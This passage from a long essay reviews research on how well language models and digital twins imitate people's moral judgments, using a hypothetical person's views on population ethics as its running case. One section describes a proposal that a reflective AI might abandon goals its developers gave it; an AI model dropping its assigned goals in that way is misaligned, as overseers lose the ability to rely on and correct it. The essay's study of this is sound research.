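The models' reasons also varied too little. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in people's and models' explanations into 60 kinds. Nine of the ten most common were the same for both, but the top ten made up 82% of the models' mentions and only 35% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. When the researchers prompted models with sets of values drawn from people's explanations, alignment with people improved by 64%, so a model can produce at least some of the missing variety when its prompt includes those values.

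Some of the gap may arise because the models and the commenters read different versions of each dilemma. The commenters had judged the original posts, but the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each dilemma so that the models would not recognise the forum. The retellings may have left out details that affected people's verdicts.

These spreads also measure disagreement among many people rather than one person's uncertainty. Ruth might be quite sure about a case that splits the forum in half, and a model that had learned to reproduce that split would match the forum perfectly but misrepresent her.

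### When two explanations fit the same choices

To imitate one person in new cases, a model has to work out why that person made their earlier choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the options. All of these doctors happen to be in family medicine. An assistant could conclude that the patient values clear explanations or likes family doctors. Both conclusions fit the patient's choices, but they lead to different recommendations when the patient needs a specialist.

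The benchmark creates this ambiguity deliberately. The researchers show a model 4, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user who always picks the option that combines a moral value, such as not harming others, with a superficial feature, such as formal language. They then swap the features, so that the option with that value is now in informal language, and ask the model which option the user will choose.

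Nine models from the GPT, Gemini and Llama families predicted the choice that followed the deeper value 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model scored below chance, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the score to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, perhaps because their reasoning often focused on the superficial features.

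More examples didn't help either, with scores of 31% after 4 examples and 30% after 20 or 40. Cohen's Bayesian formula would predict this, since both explanations fit every record equally well. The benchmark therefore measures the models' inductive bias, which favoured the superficial feature.

Ruth's everyday choices are probably ambiguous in a similar way. The option with the most total welfare is usually also one in which people live good lives, so her records would rarely show which she cares about more. A and Z separate the two, because Z has more total welfare and people in A have far better lives.

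Nothing in the examples shows which feature drove the user's choices, so a score of 30% doesn't mean the models were wrong 70% of the time. The main results also include no human score for the prediction task, so it is unclear how different the models are from people. In a separate check, people could tell which option expressed which combination of value and feature 98% of the time, but they had been told what to look for. Models also did well on this kind of check. Ashkinaze and colleagues take this to mean that the models' main difficulty is inferring the value from the choices. They also describe the perfect pairing of values and features as a worst case. In real records, a value would sometimes appear without its paired feature, which would give a model some evidence of which one drove the choices.

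### Agreement about blame, disagreement about the kidney

A model can also share people's judgment of a case but draw a different practical conclusion. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) compared models with people on scenarios in which two patients need the same kidney and one has damaged their own health, for example by heavy drinking or smoking. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations.

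On a five-point scale, people rated that patient's responsibility for the harmful behaviour at 4.42 on average, and the models rated it at 4.43. In a related set of scenarios, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the less culpable patient, and most of the rest preferred to decide at random. The models mostly decided at random, giving the kidney to the less culpable patient 9.4% of the time when using reasoning and 24.7% of the time without it.

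People's wavering is far too small to explain this gap, since it was modest in the earlier kidney experiments and partly cancels out in a group. The agreement about responsibility is weaker evidence because both averages are near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for them to differ.

Agreement between models and people also depended on the wording of the question. Reasoning models came close to people when the researchers asked whether the patient was *responsible* for missing out on the kidney. When they asked whether it was the patient's own *fault*, all groups of models assigned the patient much less fault than people did, though people's answers changed little with the wording.

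The models also rated deciding by past behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 versus 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Hosseini and colleagues examined the written reasoning in cases where a model held the patient highly responsible but still chose at random. Most of it acknowledged the patient's responsibility but set it aside for the sake of equal treatment. They think this reflects a stable commitment to fair procedures, and that training models to be acceptable assistants doesn't fully explain it. But that training could teach a model both to choose at random and to defend the choice, so the written reasoning doesn't show where the preference comes from. Extended reasoning raised the responsibility ratings in five of seven model families but didn't bring the allocations closer to people's.

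Not every model chose at random. Llama 4 Scout almost always gave the kidney to the less culpable patient. GPT-5.4-mini had the most human-like pattern of choices overall, but it chose the patient who had damaged their own health about 20% of the time, while people did so 3.2% of the time.

The researchers also varied whether this patient had known about the health risk, which had little effect on people's answers. But among models without reasoning, the share favouring the less culpable patient fell from 37% when the other patient had known of the risk to 13% when the other patient had no access to the information. This is the opposite of the error models made with the elderly mosquito, where they responded too little to a change that mattered to people. Making models more sensitive to detail in general therefore wouldn't be enough to make them more faithful.

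Ruth also accepts every step towards Z but refuses to let those steps decide her verdict, even though Z seems to follow from them. This resembles the models' answers in the kidney case, which blamed a patient but did not use that blame to decide who got the kidney. An imitator could agree with Ruth about each step and still disagree about whether the steps should decide the verdict.

### What people and models think of a whistleblower

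In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) looked for differences in the reasons behind similar verdicts from people and models. In their scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. The doctor either stays silent or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. People and five language models rated the doctor's moral character and likely motives on six-point scales. The table shows how the average ratings changed when the doctor reported the fraud. The human figures come from 125 people.

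| Rating of the doctor | Change among people | Range of changes among the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted out of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acted out of self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wanted to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought better of a doctor who spoke up, but they also suspected the doctor of more hostility and saw no greater wish to help others. Every model's answers attributed a greater wish to help to the doctor who spoke up, and none showed as large an increase in suspected hostility as people's answers did. People who suspected hostility also tended to think less of the doctor's character, and this link was significantly weaker in four of the five models.

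Comparing only character ratings would have missed most of this. Across the four versions of the story, the models' average character ratings correlated with those of this human sample at 0.90 to 0.95. These correlations can be misleading because each is calculated from only four averages. Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.92, although it gave almost identical ratings to a doctor who stayed silent (4.09) and one who went to the newspaper (4.08).

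Wu and Dreher caution that people and models gave all their ratings together, so the links between ratings don't show how either reached a verdict. Many of the models' ratings were also at the top of the scale, which can distort such links. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) has since tested four newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, on the same scenario, asking each question about motives in a separate request. Its title describes a tilt in the same direction, so the pattern probably isn't limited to the older models.

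A difference about motives could change the answer to a later question. For example, someone who admires the doctor but suspects a grudge may hesitate to trust the doctor with a secret, while the model would not. Ruth has similarly mixed feelings about the argument for Z. An imitator that tends to describe people's judgments as more one-sided than they are could answer as if she had already resolved her conflict.

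### How far these cases are from Ruth's

Apart from CENTAUR, the models in these experiments were not specially trained to imitate the people they were compared with. Researchers prompted general models, and the choice of prompt and settings can change the result a lot. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data*, reran a published comparison on a non-moral subject in 66 reasonable ways, and the correlation between human and model results ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Some of the experiments above checked for this. For instance, Hosseini and colleagues found much the same preference for random allocation when they asked each question separately or described the random option differently. But if a prompted model fails, that doesn't show that a model trained on a person's own answers would fail the same way.

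The templates were also groups rather than individuals like Ruth. An average can hide strong disagreement. People rated the campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners −1.35 on average, but the standard deviation was 2.93 points, so many of them must have approved. A group's majority answers can even contradict each other when no member's answers do, just as Ruth's most likely answers to her three claims contradicted each other. Models that imitate named individuals avoid this problem.

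Z is strange in a different way from the cases in these experiments. The elderly mosquito is an unusual phrase for an ordinary event, whereas Z is far outside anyone's experience. But philosophers have written about Z for decades, so a model has probably read the usual description and replies many times. If Schröder and colleagues are right that models go by the wording, a model might answer the standard question about Z much as people do, but stop matching them when someone changes a detail. Suppose everyone in Z had a welfare of 99 instead of a little under 1. Ruth would presumably prefer this enormous, very happy population to A, but a model that relied on the familiar wording might still call the conclusion repugnant.

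None of these experiments includes a case like that. None of them shows people and models a conflict among their own answers and then compares what they give up.

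## Comparisons of individual people with models built to answer as them

The experiments described so far compared models with the average or spread of a group's answers. Other researchers have built a separate model for each of a thousand or more real people and compared each model with the person it was meant to copy. A model trained to imitate Ruth would have to pass the same kind of test.

### How researchers build and score a digital twin

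To test a digital twin, researchers give a language model a record of someone's survey answers or an interview transcript, leaving out the answers to the test questions. Then they compare the twin's answers to those questions with the person's.

Researchers usually score a twin by its accuracy, meaning either how often it picks the same option as the person or how close its answer is to the person's on a rating scale. On a seven-point scale, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one point out of a possible six, so its accuracy is 0.833. Researchers often divide accuracy by the person's test-retest reliability, as in the invented table for Ruth.

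A twin can be accurate without containing any information about the person. If nine people in ten reject a statement, a model that always rejects it is 90% accurate. Correlation across people is a better test of whether the personal record made a difference, because it is high only if people who gave higher answers have twins that also gave higher answers. But it does not detect errors that all the twins share.

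An example adapted from Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, shows how one measure can improve while the other stays the same. Suppose Ruth rates Z at 2 out of 7, and a neighbour of the same age, religion and politics rates it at 4. Twins with only this demographic information rate it 3 for both people. Twins with full records rate it 3 for Ruth and 5 for the neighbour. Every twin is still one point off, so accuracy hasn't changed, but the twins with full records correctly rate Z lower for Ruth than for her neighbour.

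Some studies instead calculate a correlation across questions for each person, called a profile correlation. It tends to be higher because nearly everyone agrees more with certain statements than with others, and a model of the average person would reproduce that pattern.

### The early results

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test, described in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and have since rerun it with a newer model. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that covers politics, religion, family and trust in institutions, and answered most of the same questions again two weeks later. In the 2024 version, models given the interview transcripts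 matched the participants' first answers 85% as accurately as the participants' own second answers did.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, instead used a questionnaire dataset, Twin-2K-500, with answers from more than 2,000 people to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The AI twins were 72% accurate on questions left out of the prompt, which is 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers when retested.

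These percentages sound closer to perfect than they are. Park and colleagues' participants repeated their own General Social Survey answers 79.5% of the time when retested. Giving everyone the sample's most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, or 75% of the retest figure. A score of 85% is therefore only about 40% of the way from that baseline to matching each person as well as they match themselves.

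Both projects also tested the twins mainly on well-known surveys and experiments, which the models may have met in training.

### New questions for the same people

Peng and colleagues, a team based mostly at Columbia University, asked 1,784 of the people in Twin-2K-500 new questions. They ran 19 studies with 164 outcomes and registered their measures in advance. The topics included the fairness of surcharges, hiring by algorithm, political donations, privacy and the sharing of false news. They gave the same questions to the twins, which were built with OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

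| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Answers to 14 demographic questions | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A model that knew nothing about the person achieved nearly 90% of the twins' improvement over random answers. Adding the full record raised accuracy by 0.014 over that model and by 0.002 over a model given only demographics, and the latter gain was not statistically significant. The full record improved correlation more, but the resulting 0.197 is still low and accounts for only about 4% of the variation in people's answers.

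These figures aren't adjusted for people's own inconsistency, but that can't explain much of the shortfall. The sacrificial dilemmas in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study had a retest correlation of 0.66. If the new questions were no more stable than that, a twin that captured everything stable about each person could still reach a correlation of about 0.81 (the square root of 0.66).

The records seem to be part of the problem. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model for each outcome, using the same personal records and up to 650 other participants' answers to the question being predicted. Its average correlation stayed below 0.29. So the 500 answers probably don't contain most of what determines how someone responds to an unfamiliar question, at least in a form that either method could use. But the conventional model needed answers from about 180 people to match the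 twins' correlation, while the twins needed none.

Changing the model made little difference. The team tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek, a GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data, and CENTAUR, the model trained on millions of responses from psychology experiments. Ordinary GPT-4.1 with the temperature set to zero did best overall, raising the correlation to 0.232, while CENTAUR did worse than GPT.

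### How the twins' answers differed from people's

Peng and colleagues then described five patterns of distortion in the errors. One was insufficient individuation: the twins were too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. With all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.252 away from its own human's, but only 0.175 away from the model's answer when it was given no information about any person. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because people's answers contain random variation that two outputs of one model don't share.

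The twins' answers were also stereotyped. They were closest, at an average distance of 0.132, to the answers of twins given only demographic information. So even with 500 of Ruth's answers in its prompt, a twin might respond much as it would for any woman of her age, religion and politics.

The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate politics and religious attendance, a pattern Peng and colleagues call representation bias. The average accuracy of a thousand twins may therefore overstate how accurate a twin is for someone with unusual views.

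The fourth distortion was ideological. In a study of attitudes to redistribution, the twins' answers expressed more trust in other people, and more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, than those of the people they imitated. In other studies, the twins' answers were more favourable to people who donate to both political parties, more accepting of hiring algorithms, and less likely to describe targeted advertising as intrusive. DAPLab, the Columbia group's laboratory, also describes a "blue-shift", in which richer descriptions of people lead to more progressive answers.

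In a study of fees and surcharges, the twins' average rating of the fairness of pricing practices closely matched the human average. But the ratings varied less among twins than among people, and the twins favoured government regulation more than people did. Liberals supported regulation more than conservatives did in both groups, but the twins exaggerated liberals' support. A twin could therefore be right about how unfair a typical person finds a surcharge and still wrongly predict what its own human counterpart thinks the government should do about it.

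Results on value questions in general were mixed. Correlations were higher on questions about conflict, personality and helping others. They were lower on political questions and on questions where one answer would make the person look better, because twins seemed more likely to give the respectable answer. A twin may therefore fail to reproduce an ugly preference that the person would admit to.

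### Twins that are more rational than their humans

The fifth distortion, hyper-rationality, bears most directly on value contradictions. The twins knew far more than people about fees, showed stronger quantitative reasoning, and were more likely to report choosing online content to influence later recommendations. Unlike the people they imitated, the twins didn't show the attraction effect, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than an existing one makes the existing one more popular. The effect is similar to the behavior of Morgenbesser's diner, who changes his order on hearing about a pie he doesn't want.

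In some cases, though, the twins showed a human bias more strongly than the humans did. Peng and colleagues tested whether people tend to stay with a preselected option. Their participants did so in a new scenario about green energy but not in a famous one about organ donation. The twins showed no effect in the green energy scenario but a strong one in the organ donation scenario, probably because the model's training text included the published result. Similarly, reminders about accuracy made the twins better at choosing true over false headlines to share, as earlier research would predict, but didn't reliably change what people shared.

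These results strengthen the earlier worry that a model might give the standard reaction to Z but stop answering as Ruth would when a detail changes.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a similar pattern in several other models. They reused the Twin-2K-500 data to test twins on 17 judgment and decision-making tasks. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, about the same as Toubia and colleagues had reported. But correlations across people on individual questions were mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were within the range random answers would produce. Profile correlations were much higher.

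Zhang and Ma also checked whether the twins reproduced 16 biases tested in the human sample. The best model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced 11, and the others reproduced between five and seven. For example, people's estimates of the number of African countries shift towards any number they have just seen, but three of the models gave the right answer, 54, at least 92% of the time.

Another task tests for omission bias in moral judgment, the common tendency to treat harm caused by acting as worse than greater harm allowed by doing nothing. In a scenario about a vaccine that carries some risk of its own, about 45% of people typically refuse it. Refusal rates for five sets of twins ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%. Philosophers disagree about whether this distinction is a mistake or a sound moral principle, but a twin that drops it no longer represents the person's view, and would probably also answer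 sacrificial dilemmas differently from that person.

None of the DeepSeek models reproduced the framing effect either, in which people take different risks depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. A person who does this makes inconsistent judgments, and a twin with a stable attitude to risk would not reproduce that inconsistency. This is only indirect evidence about contradictions, because the tests for 11 of the 16 biases compare separate groups, which can't show that any one person was inconsistent.

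### Attitudes that fit together too well

In the new version of their study, Park and colleagues also found that twins' answers to different survey questions correlate more strongly with one another than people's do. The average correlation was 0.12 for people, 0.36 for twins with only demographic information, and 0.21 for twins with both the interview and survey answers. Twins' attitudes also followed political ideology too closely, with average correlations of 0.26 for people, 0.57 for demographic twins, and 0.38 for those with interview and survey answers.

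Suppose two yes-or-no questions each split the population in half, and most people who say yes to one also say yes to the other. With the human correlation of 0.12, 44% of people would say yes to one question and no to the other. With a correlation of 0.21, about 40% would, and with 0.36, only 32% would. Some of the difference is due to random variation in people's answers, which weakens the correlations between them. But correcting for that with the participants' retest correlation of 0.76 would only raise the human figure from 0.12 to about 0.16.

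Zhang and Ma's results on personality support the same conclusion. Many questions were more strongly related to the trait they were meant to measure when the twins answered them than when the people did.

An unusual combination of opinions can be consistent, such as opposing both abortion and the death penalty. A model that works out a person's answers from a general outlook will tend to lose both unusual combinations and contradictory ones. Suppose Ruth's record shows that she cares a lot about equality and about the number of happy people. Her twin might accept Z because it follows from those concerns, or it might reject both Z and one of the steps leading to it so that its answers agree. Ruth accepts the steps but rejects Z, and she doesn't try to resolve the contradiction.

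This error is the opposite of one discussed earlier, in which a model that always gives the most likely answer to each separate question can contradict itself even though the person never does. A twin could make both errors at once, losing Ruth's contradictions and acquiring others she doesn't have.

### A rerun with a newer model

Park and colleagues' new version is partly a reply to the Columbia study. It uses Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, to repeat the original comparison, and it tests for many of the same distortions. The table gives its results on the General Social Survey.

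| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Share of retest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Smaller model with the same records, after fine-tuning | 75.2% | 95% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Rich personal records made much more difference here than in the Columbia study. The twins with the fullest records agreed with the people they modeled 73% of the time and with a model that knew nothing about the person 64% of the time, so they were no longer closer to the generic model. They agreed with the person slightly more often than with a demographic stereotype. They also had almost no overall political lean, and their accuracy varied by education and income no more than people's own consistency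 did.

The newer model may explain some of this, but the questions were also easier to predict from the records. Much of the survey covers attitudes, and the fullest prompts included the person's answers to the rest of the same survey. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten more. Park and colleagues removed questions that duplicated others, but their test still required the model to fill gaps in a well-documented part of someone's life, while Peng and colleagues' test required it to predict reactions to new situations. Value questions about enormous populations are more like those in the second test, and are further from the records than anything in that test.

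Extra material about a person helps only if it is relevant. Removing a random 80% of the interview lowered accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points. In Zhang and Ma's study, a few personal details chosen for their relevance to personality predicted personality nearly as well as the full record. Ten questions about who should exist might improve Ruth's twin more than hours of conversation about her childhood, unless her childhood is why she objects to Z.

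Hyper-rationality persisted with the newer model. Park and colleagues had participants play games for real money, including one in which a player decides how much to share with someone else. The twins' choices leaned too far towards keeping the most money. Adding survey or interview data didn't correct this, and it made the twins worse at distinguishing generous people from selfish ones. The correlation with people's choices was 0.56 for demographic twins and 0.45 to 0.50 for twins with survey or interview data. People's own choices were consistent, with a retest correlation of 0.90.

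Five of the researchers have a financial interest in such simulations. Three co-founded Simile, which develops them, a fourth owns equity in Simile, and a fifth co-founded another company in the field. The researchers collected their data before either company existed, and they report the failures as well as the improvements.

### What training adds to prompting

Qwen3.5-27B, the smaller model in the table, scored 69.0% with the full records in its prompt and 75.2% after fine-tuning, which was higher than the much larger Claude model's score. The team fine-tuned it on other participants' records and survey answers, then tested it on people who were not in the training data. It scored 62.2% when trained on demographics and answers alone, so the gain depended on learning to use a detailed record. Fine-tuning also brought the correlations between attitudes closer to those in people's real answers,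 but in the money games the fine-tuned model gave almost everyone the same answer.

Researchers could try this with Z by asking thousands of people about A, A+, B and Z, training a model to predict their answers from personal records, and then giving it Ruth's record. The model would have been trained on the question, even though it would still be new to Ruth. The result would be a well-informed guess based on people like her, which may be wrong if she differs from them in a way her record doesn't show. The method also needs people who have already given the kind of answer it predicts, and no such group exists for views formed over months of reflection.

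Nearly all of these comparisons share that limit, because participants answered each question in one sitting and the twins had to match that quick answer. The second round two weeks later measured how much people's answers had shifted, but nobody gave the participants arguments to think about in between. Few of the questions were extreme. The most extreme were tasks like the vaccine scenario, which people can easily imagine facing.

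### A model trained on one philosopher's writing

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) compared Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will, with a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 fine-tuned on his writing. Dennett and the model answered the same ten philosophical questions. The model answered each question four times, and the researchers used the first answers it gave without picking the best.

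The researchers then showed 425 people the five answers to each question and asked which was Dennett's. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The 25 experts on his work were right 51% of the time, though the researchers had expected 80%. If the experts guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise the real answer, they recognised it about 39% of the time. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants did little better than chance.

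The experts picked one of the model's answers as Dennett's more often than they picked his own when the question was whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs. But an answer that experts mistake for Dennett's may still state a view he rejected. The experts may also have judged style as much as content, so a correct guess doesn't show that the model got his views wrong. Asking Dennett which of the model's 40 answers he agreed with would have directly tested whether they matched his views.

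The answers were short, and the researchers stress that this was not a Turing test, because nobody could ask follow-up questions. Such questions would have shown whether the model could defend a position as he did, and whether its four answers to a question were compatible.

A current model would probably fool the experts more often than GPT-3 did. It would also have an advantage over any imitator of Ruth, because Dennett published books and articles about such questions for decades. He died in 2024, so anyone who asks the model about a case he never discussed can check its answer only against what he wrote about other cases.

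## Whether longer reasoning brings models closer to people or further away

Most of the digital twins wrote little or no reasoning before answering each question. An imitator in HCH or QACI would write pages of reasoning first, and when given the argument about Z, it would have to decide which of Ruth's claims to give up. The extra reasoning could help it use what it knows about her, but could also make its answer less like hers, since people rarely reason at such length before answering.

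### What one benchmark found about size, reasoning and training

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers, from opinion surveys to economic games and moral dilemmas. For each question, a model predicted what share of a group would choose each option. Its score was

$$S=100\left(1-\frac{TVD(P,Q)}{TVD(P,U)}\right)$$

Here $P$ is the people's actual shares, $Q$ is the model's prediction, and $U$ gives every option the same share. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences between two sets of shares. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than $U$ scores 0. (In practice the researchers divided by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula fails when people split evenly.)

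The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, which is like predicting that 62% or 98% of people will answer yes to a yes-or-no question when 80% do. Each doubling in model size added roughly the same number of points, so current models would probably do better than these, which all date from 2025 or earlier. Scores were lower for moral dilemmas than for survey questions about attitudes.

More reasoning at answer time made almost no difference:

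| Model | Score with less reasoning | Score with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.80 | 39.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.55 | 33.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.89 | 33.16 |
| o4-mini | 27.77 | 28.99 |

Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning is too rational to match people who often answer by rule of thumb. But these models were estimating percentages for a population, so the result may not hold when a model reasons as one person would.

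The benchmark also compared 13 base models, which only predict text, with their instruction-tuned versions, which have been trained further to act as assistants. Where people nearly all agreed, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and vanished at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, on a scale from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (an even split). For a yes-or-no question, 0.8 is a split of about 76 to 24. On more divided questions, tuning made the predictions worse.

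This fits how the two kinds of training work. Training penalises a base model heavily for giving too little probability to something people do write, as the model in the opening example did by putting 99.9% on yes. Training with rewards favours whichever answer gets the highest reward, so probability concentrates on that answer. Part of the pattern may have other causes, though. A base model that has learned little and spreads its probability evenly will match people whenever they split evenly. The researchers also measured the models differently, reading base models' probabilities directly but asking tuned models to state percentages.

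Training a model to be a useful assistant may therefore make it worse at imitating people on disputed value questions. Most people may reject Z, and a tuned model could predict that well, but they probably disagree much more about what to give up to reject it. In the earlier example where Ruth is equally likely to give up any of her three claims, the normalised entropy is 1, the level at which tuning did the most harm.

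CENTAUR, the model trained on psychology experiments, kept more of the variation in people's answers, but scored only 8.54. An instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model scored 16.56 and did better on questions where people agreed.

### Reasoning as a particular person

Reasoning helped in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which tested how well models could answer as individual survey respondents. Turning on a "thinking" mode raised the correlation with the real respondents' answers by 0.073 for Qwen 3 and by 0.036 for Gemma 4, but did not change it significantly for Ministral 3. The best result rose from 0.504 to 0.590. Thinking helped most in setups that already matched people well.

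In other studies, longer reasoning had little or no effect. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), Pew Research Center found similar match rates at low, medium and high reasoning settings. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports no improvement from extended reasoning in GPT-5. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), GPT-5.2 with reasoning was hardly better than an older model without it at predicting where people would first click, and it was worse at predicting their answers to multiple-choice follow-up questions. None of these tasks involved a conflict of values.

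How developers teach a model to reason may matter more than how long it reasons. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that models trained with rewards for automatically checkable answers were significantly worse at predicting how people's labels would vary when people disagreed a lot. Forcing the models to reason for longer didn't help. This training teaches a model to look for one right answer, which a question like Ruth's may not have.

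Reasoning also improves some abilities more than others. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), people and models chose which clues to look at and then made a final choice. Extended reasoning cut eight models' losses by 10.9 percentage points on the final choice but by only 3.0 points on the choice of clues, where they remained well behind people. A month of reflection consists largely of choosing what to read and whom to ask. An imitator could draw sensible conclusions from what it had read and still choose different reading, and different people to ask, than Ruth would.

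The content of the reasoning matters too. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) compared how digital twins and the people they copied explained their answers. The twins were much more analytical, averaging 2.18 against the people's 1.31 when explaining their reactions to mailers. Twins whose stated reasons were closer to their person's also predicted that person's ratings and rankings more accurately. Longer reasoning might help an imitator of Ruth if it resembled her own reasoning, but the models' usual style is more analytical than most people's.

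### An early test of what models do with circular preferences

Before most of this work, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) proposed a way reasoning could destabilise a model's values, in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*. An AI that works on long tasks has to notice when a plan is failing. It can do so by stepping back to a more general goal, planning again with everything it now knows, and checking whether it would do something different. If it does this at every level, it will eventually examine the goals its developers gave it, and may then abandon any that it kept only because it had never examined them. The researchers call this counterfactual priority change.

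An imitator could fail in the same way. Its most general goal is to work out what Ruth would say about Z. After pages of argument, it might mistake that goal for working out whether Z is better, and answer that question instead.

Lucassen and colleagues ran three small tests on OpenAI models. In one, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 started solving quadratic equations by factoring, which was bound to fail. The researchers interrupted at intervals to ask whether to change method. GPT-4 became more likely to say yes shortly before it switched, as expected of a capable planner under the proposal, but GPT-3.5-turbo didn't. However, different wordings of the question produced quite different answers, and the researchers had no good basis for choosing among them. In another test, which used three slot machines, successive GPT-4 models showed no clear improvement in switching.

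The most relevant test was of preference cycles, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The researchers asked the models to choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion, looked for cycles in their choices, and asked whether to remove them. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. It also chose to remove all of its cycles, whether it was asked about keeping or removing them.

In a card game a cycle is plainly a mistake, because the cards are only a means of winning. Ruth's judgments also form a cycle, but she might keep them and give up transitivity. A model that removes every cycle couldn't imitate that choice. But the test didn't have the models play a particular person or compare them with people, and both models are long out of date. No later study seems to have repeated it with moral judgments. Researchers have since focused on how models' answers change over long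 conversations.

### Whether an assigned character lasts

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews about the character, and in others users asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan. At ten points along the way, the researchers tested the model's personality, its knowledge of the character's life and its willingness to answer harmful requests.

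The models drifted from their assigned characters as the conversations went on, and drifted faster when they were helping with tasks. Their personality scores moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model with no character assigned. By the last round, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished a character's answers from those of the model without a character. One model playing Lestat at first answered a violent question in character, but refused it outright after 102 rounds. All the conversations fitted well within the length the models could read. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted.

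Luz de Araujo and colleagues had no human comparison group. People may also answer differently after 100 rounds of questions, but they have no reason to become more like an AI assistant. The larger uncertainty is whether the results apply to imitations of ordinary people. Ruth has a less distinctive manner than a vampire character, so an AI imitating her could lose most of its resemblance to her without an obvious change in tone.

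Drift appeared much sooner in an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues, described in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. A common explanation, reviewed in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that the character description loses influence as the conversation grows. The model's tendency to agree with the user may add to the drift.

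But models don't always drift towards the assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks a direction in a model's internal activity that separates its assistant character from others. In 100 conversations on each topic, each up to 15 turns long, models stayed close to the assistant while coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI self-awareness. A conversation about population ethics is philosophical but isn't about the model itself, so it is hard to say which way an imitator of Ruth would drift.

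Even the assistant character can change during long tasks. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured this drift in coding sessions with 23 models from ten organisations, and found that a model's level of reasoning didn't by itself predict how far it drifted. Condensing the earlier conversation into a summary didn't reliably undo the drift. In designs where copies of a person pass on notes, the notes may therefore carry the drift too. Starting each copy from a fresh description of Ruth should help, but it wouldn't correct mistakes already in the notes.

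### Changing a moral view under argument

A faithful imitator should change its mind when the person it imitates would. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had pairs of models debate 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions for ten rounds, then asked the original questions again. GPT-5's stated positions shifted in 54.7% of cases, DeepSeek V3.1's in 44.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 24.9%. GPT-5's positions shifted even more often, in 72.7% of cases, when the other model argued one side by supplying relevant information.

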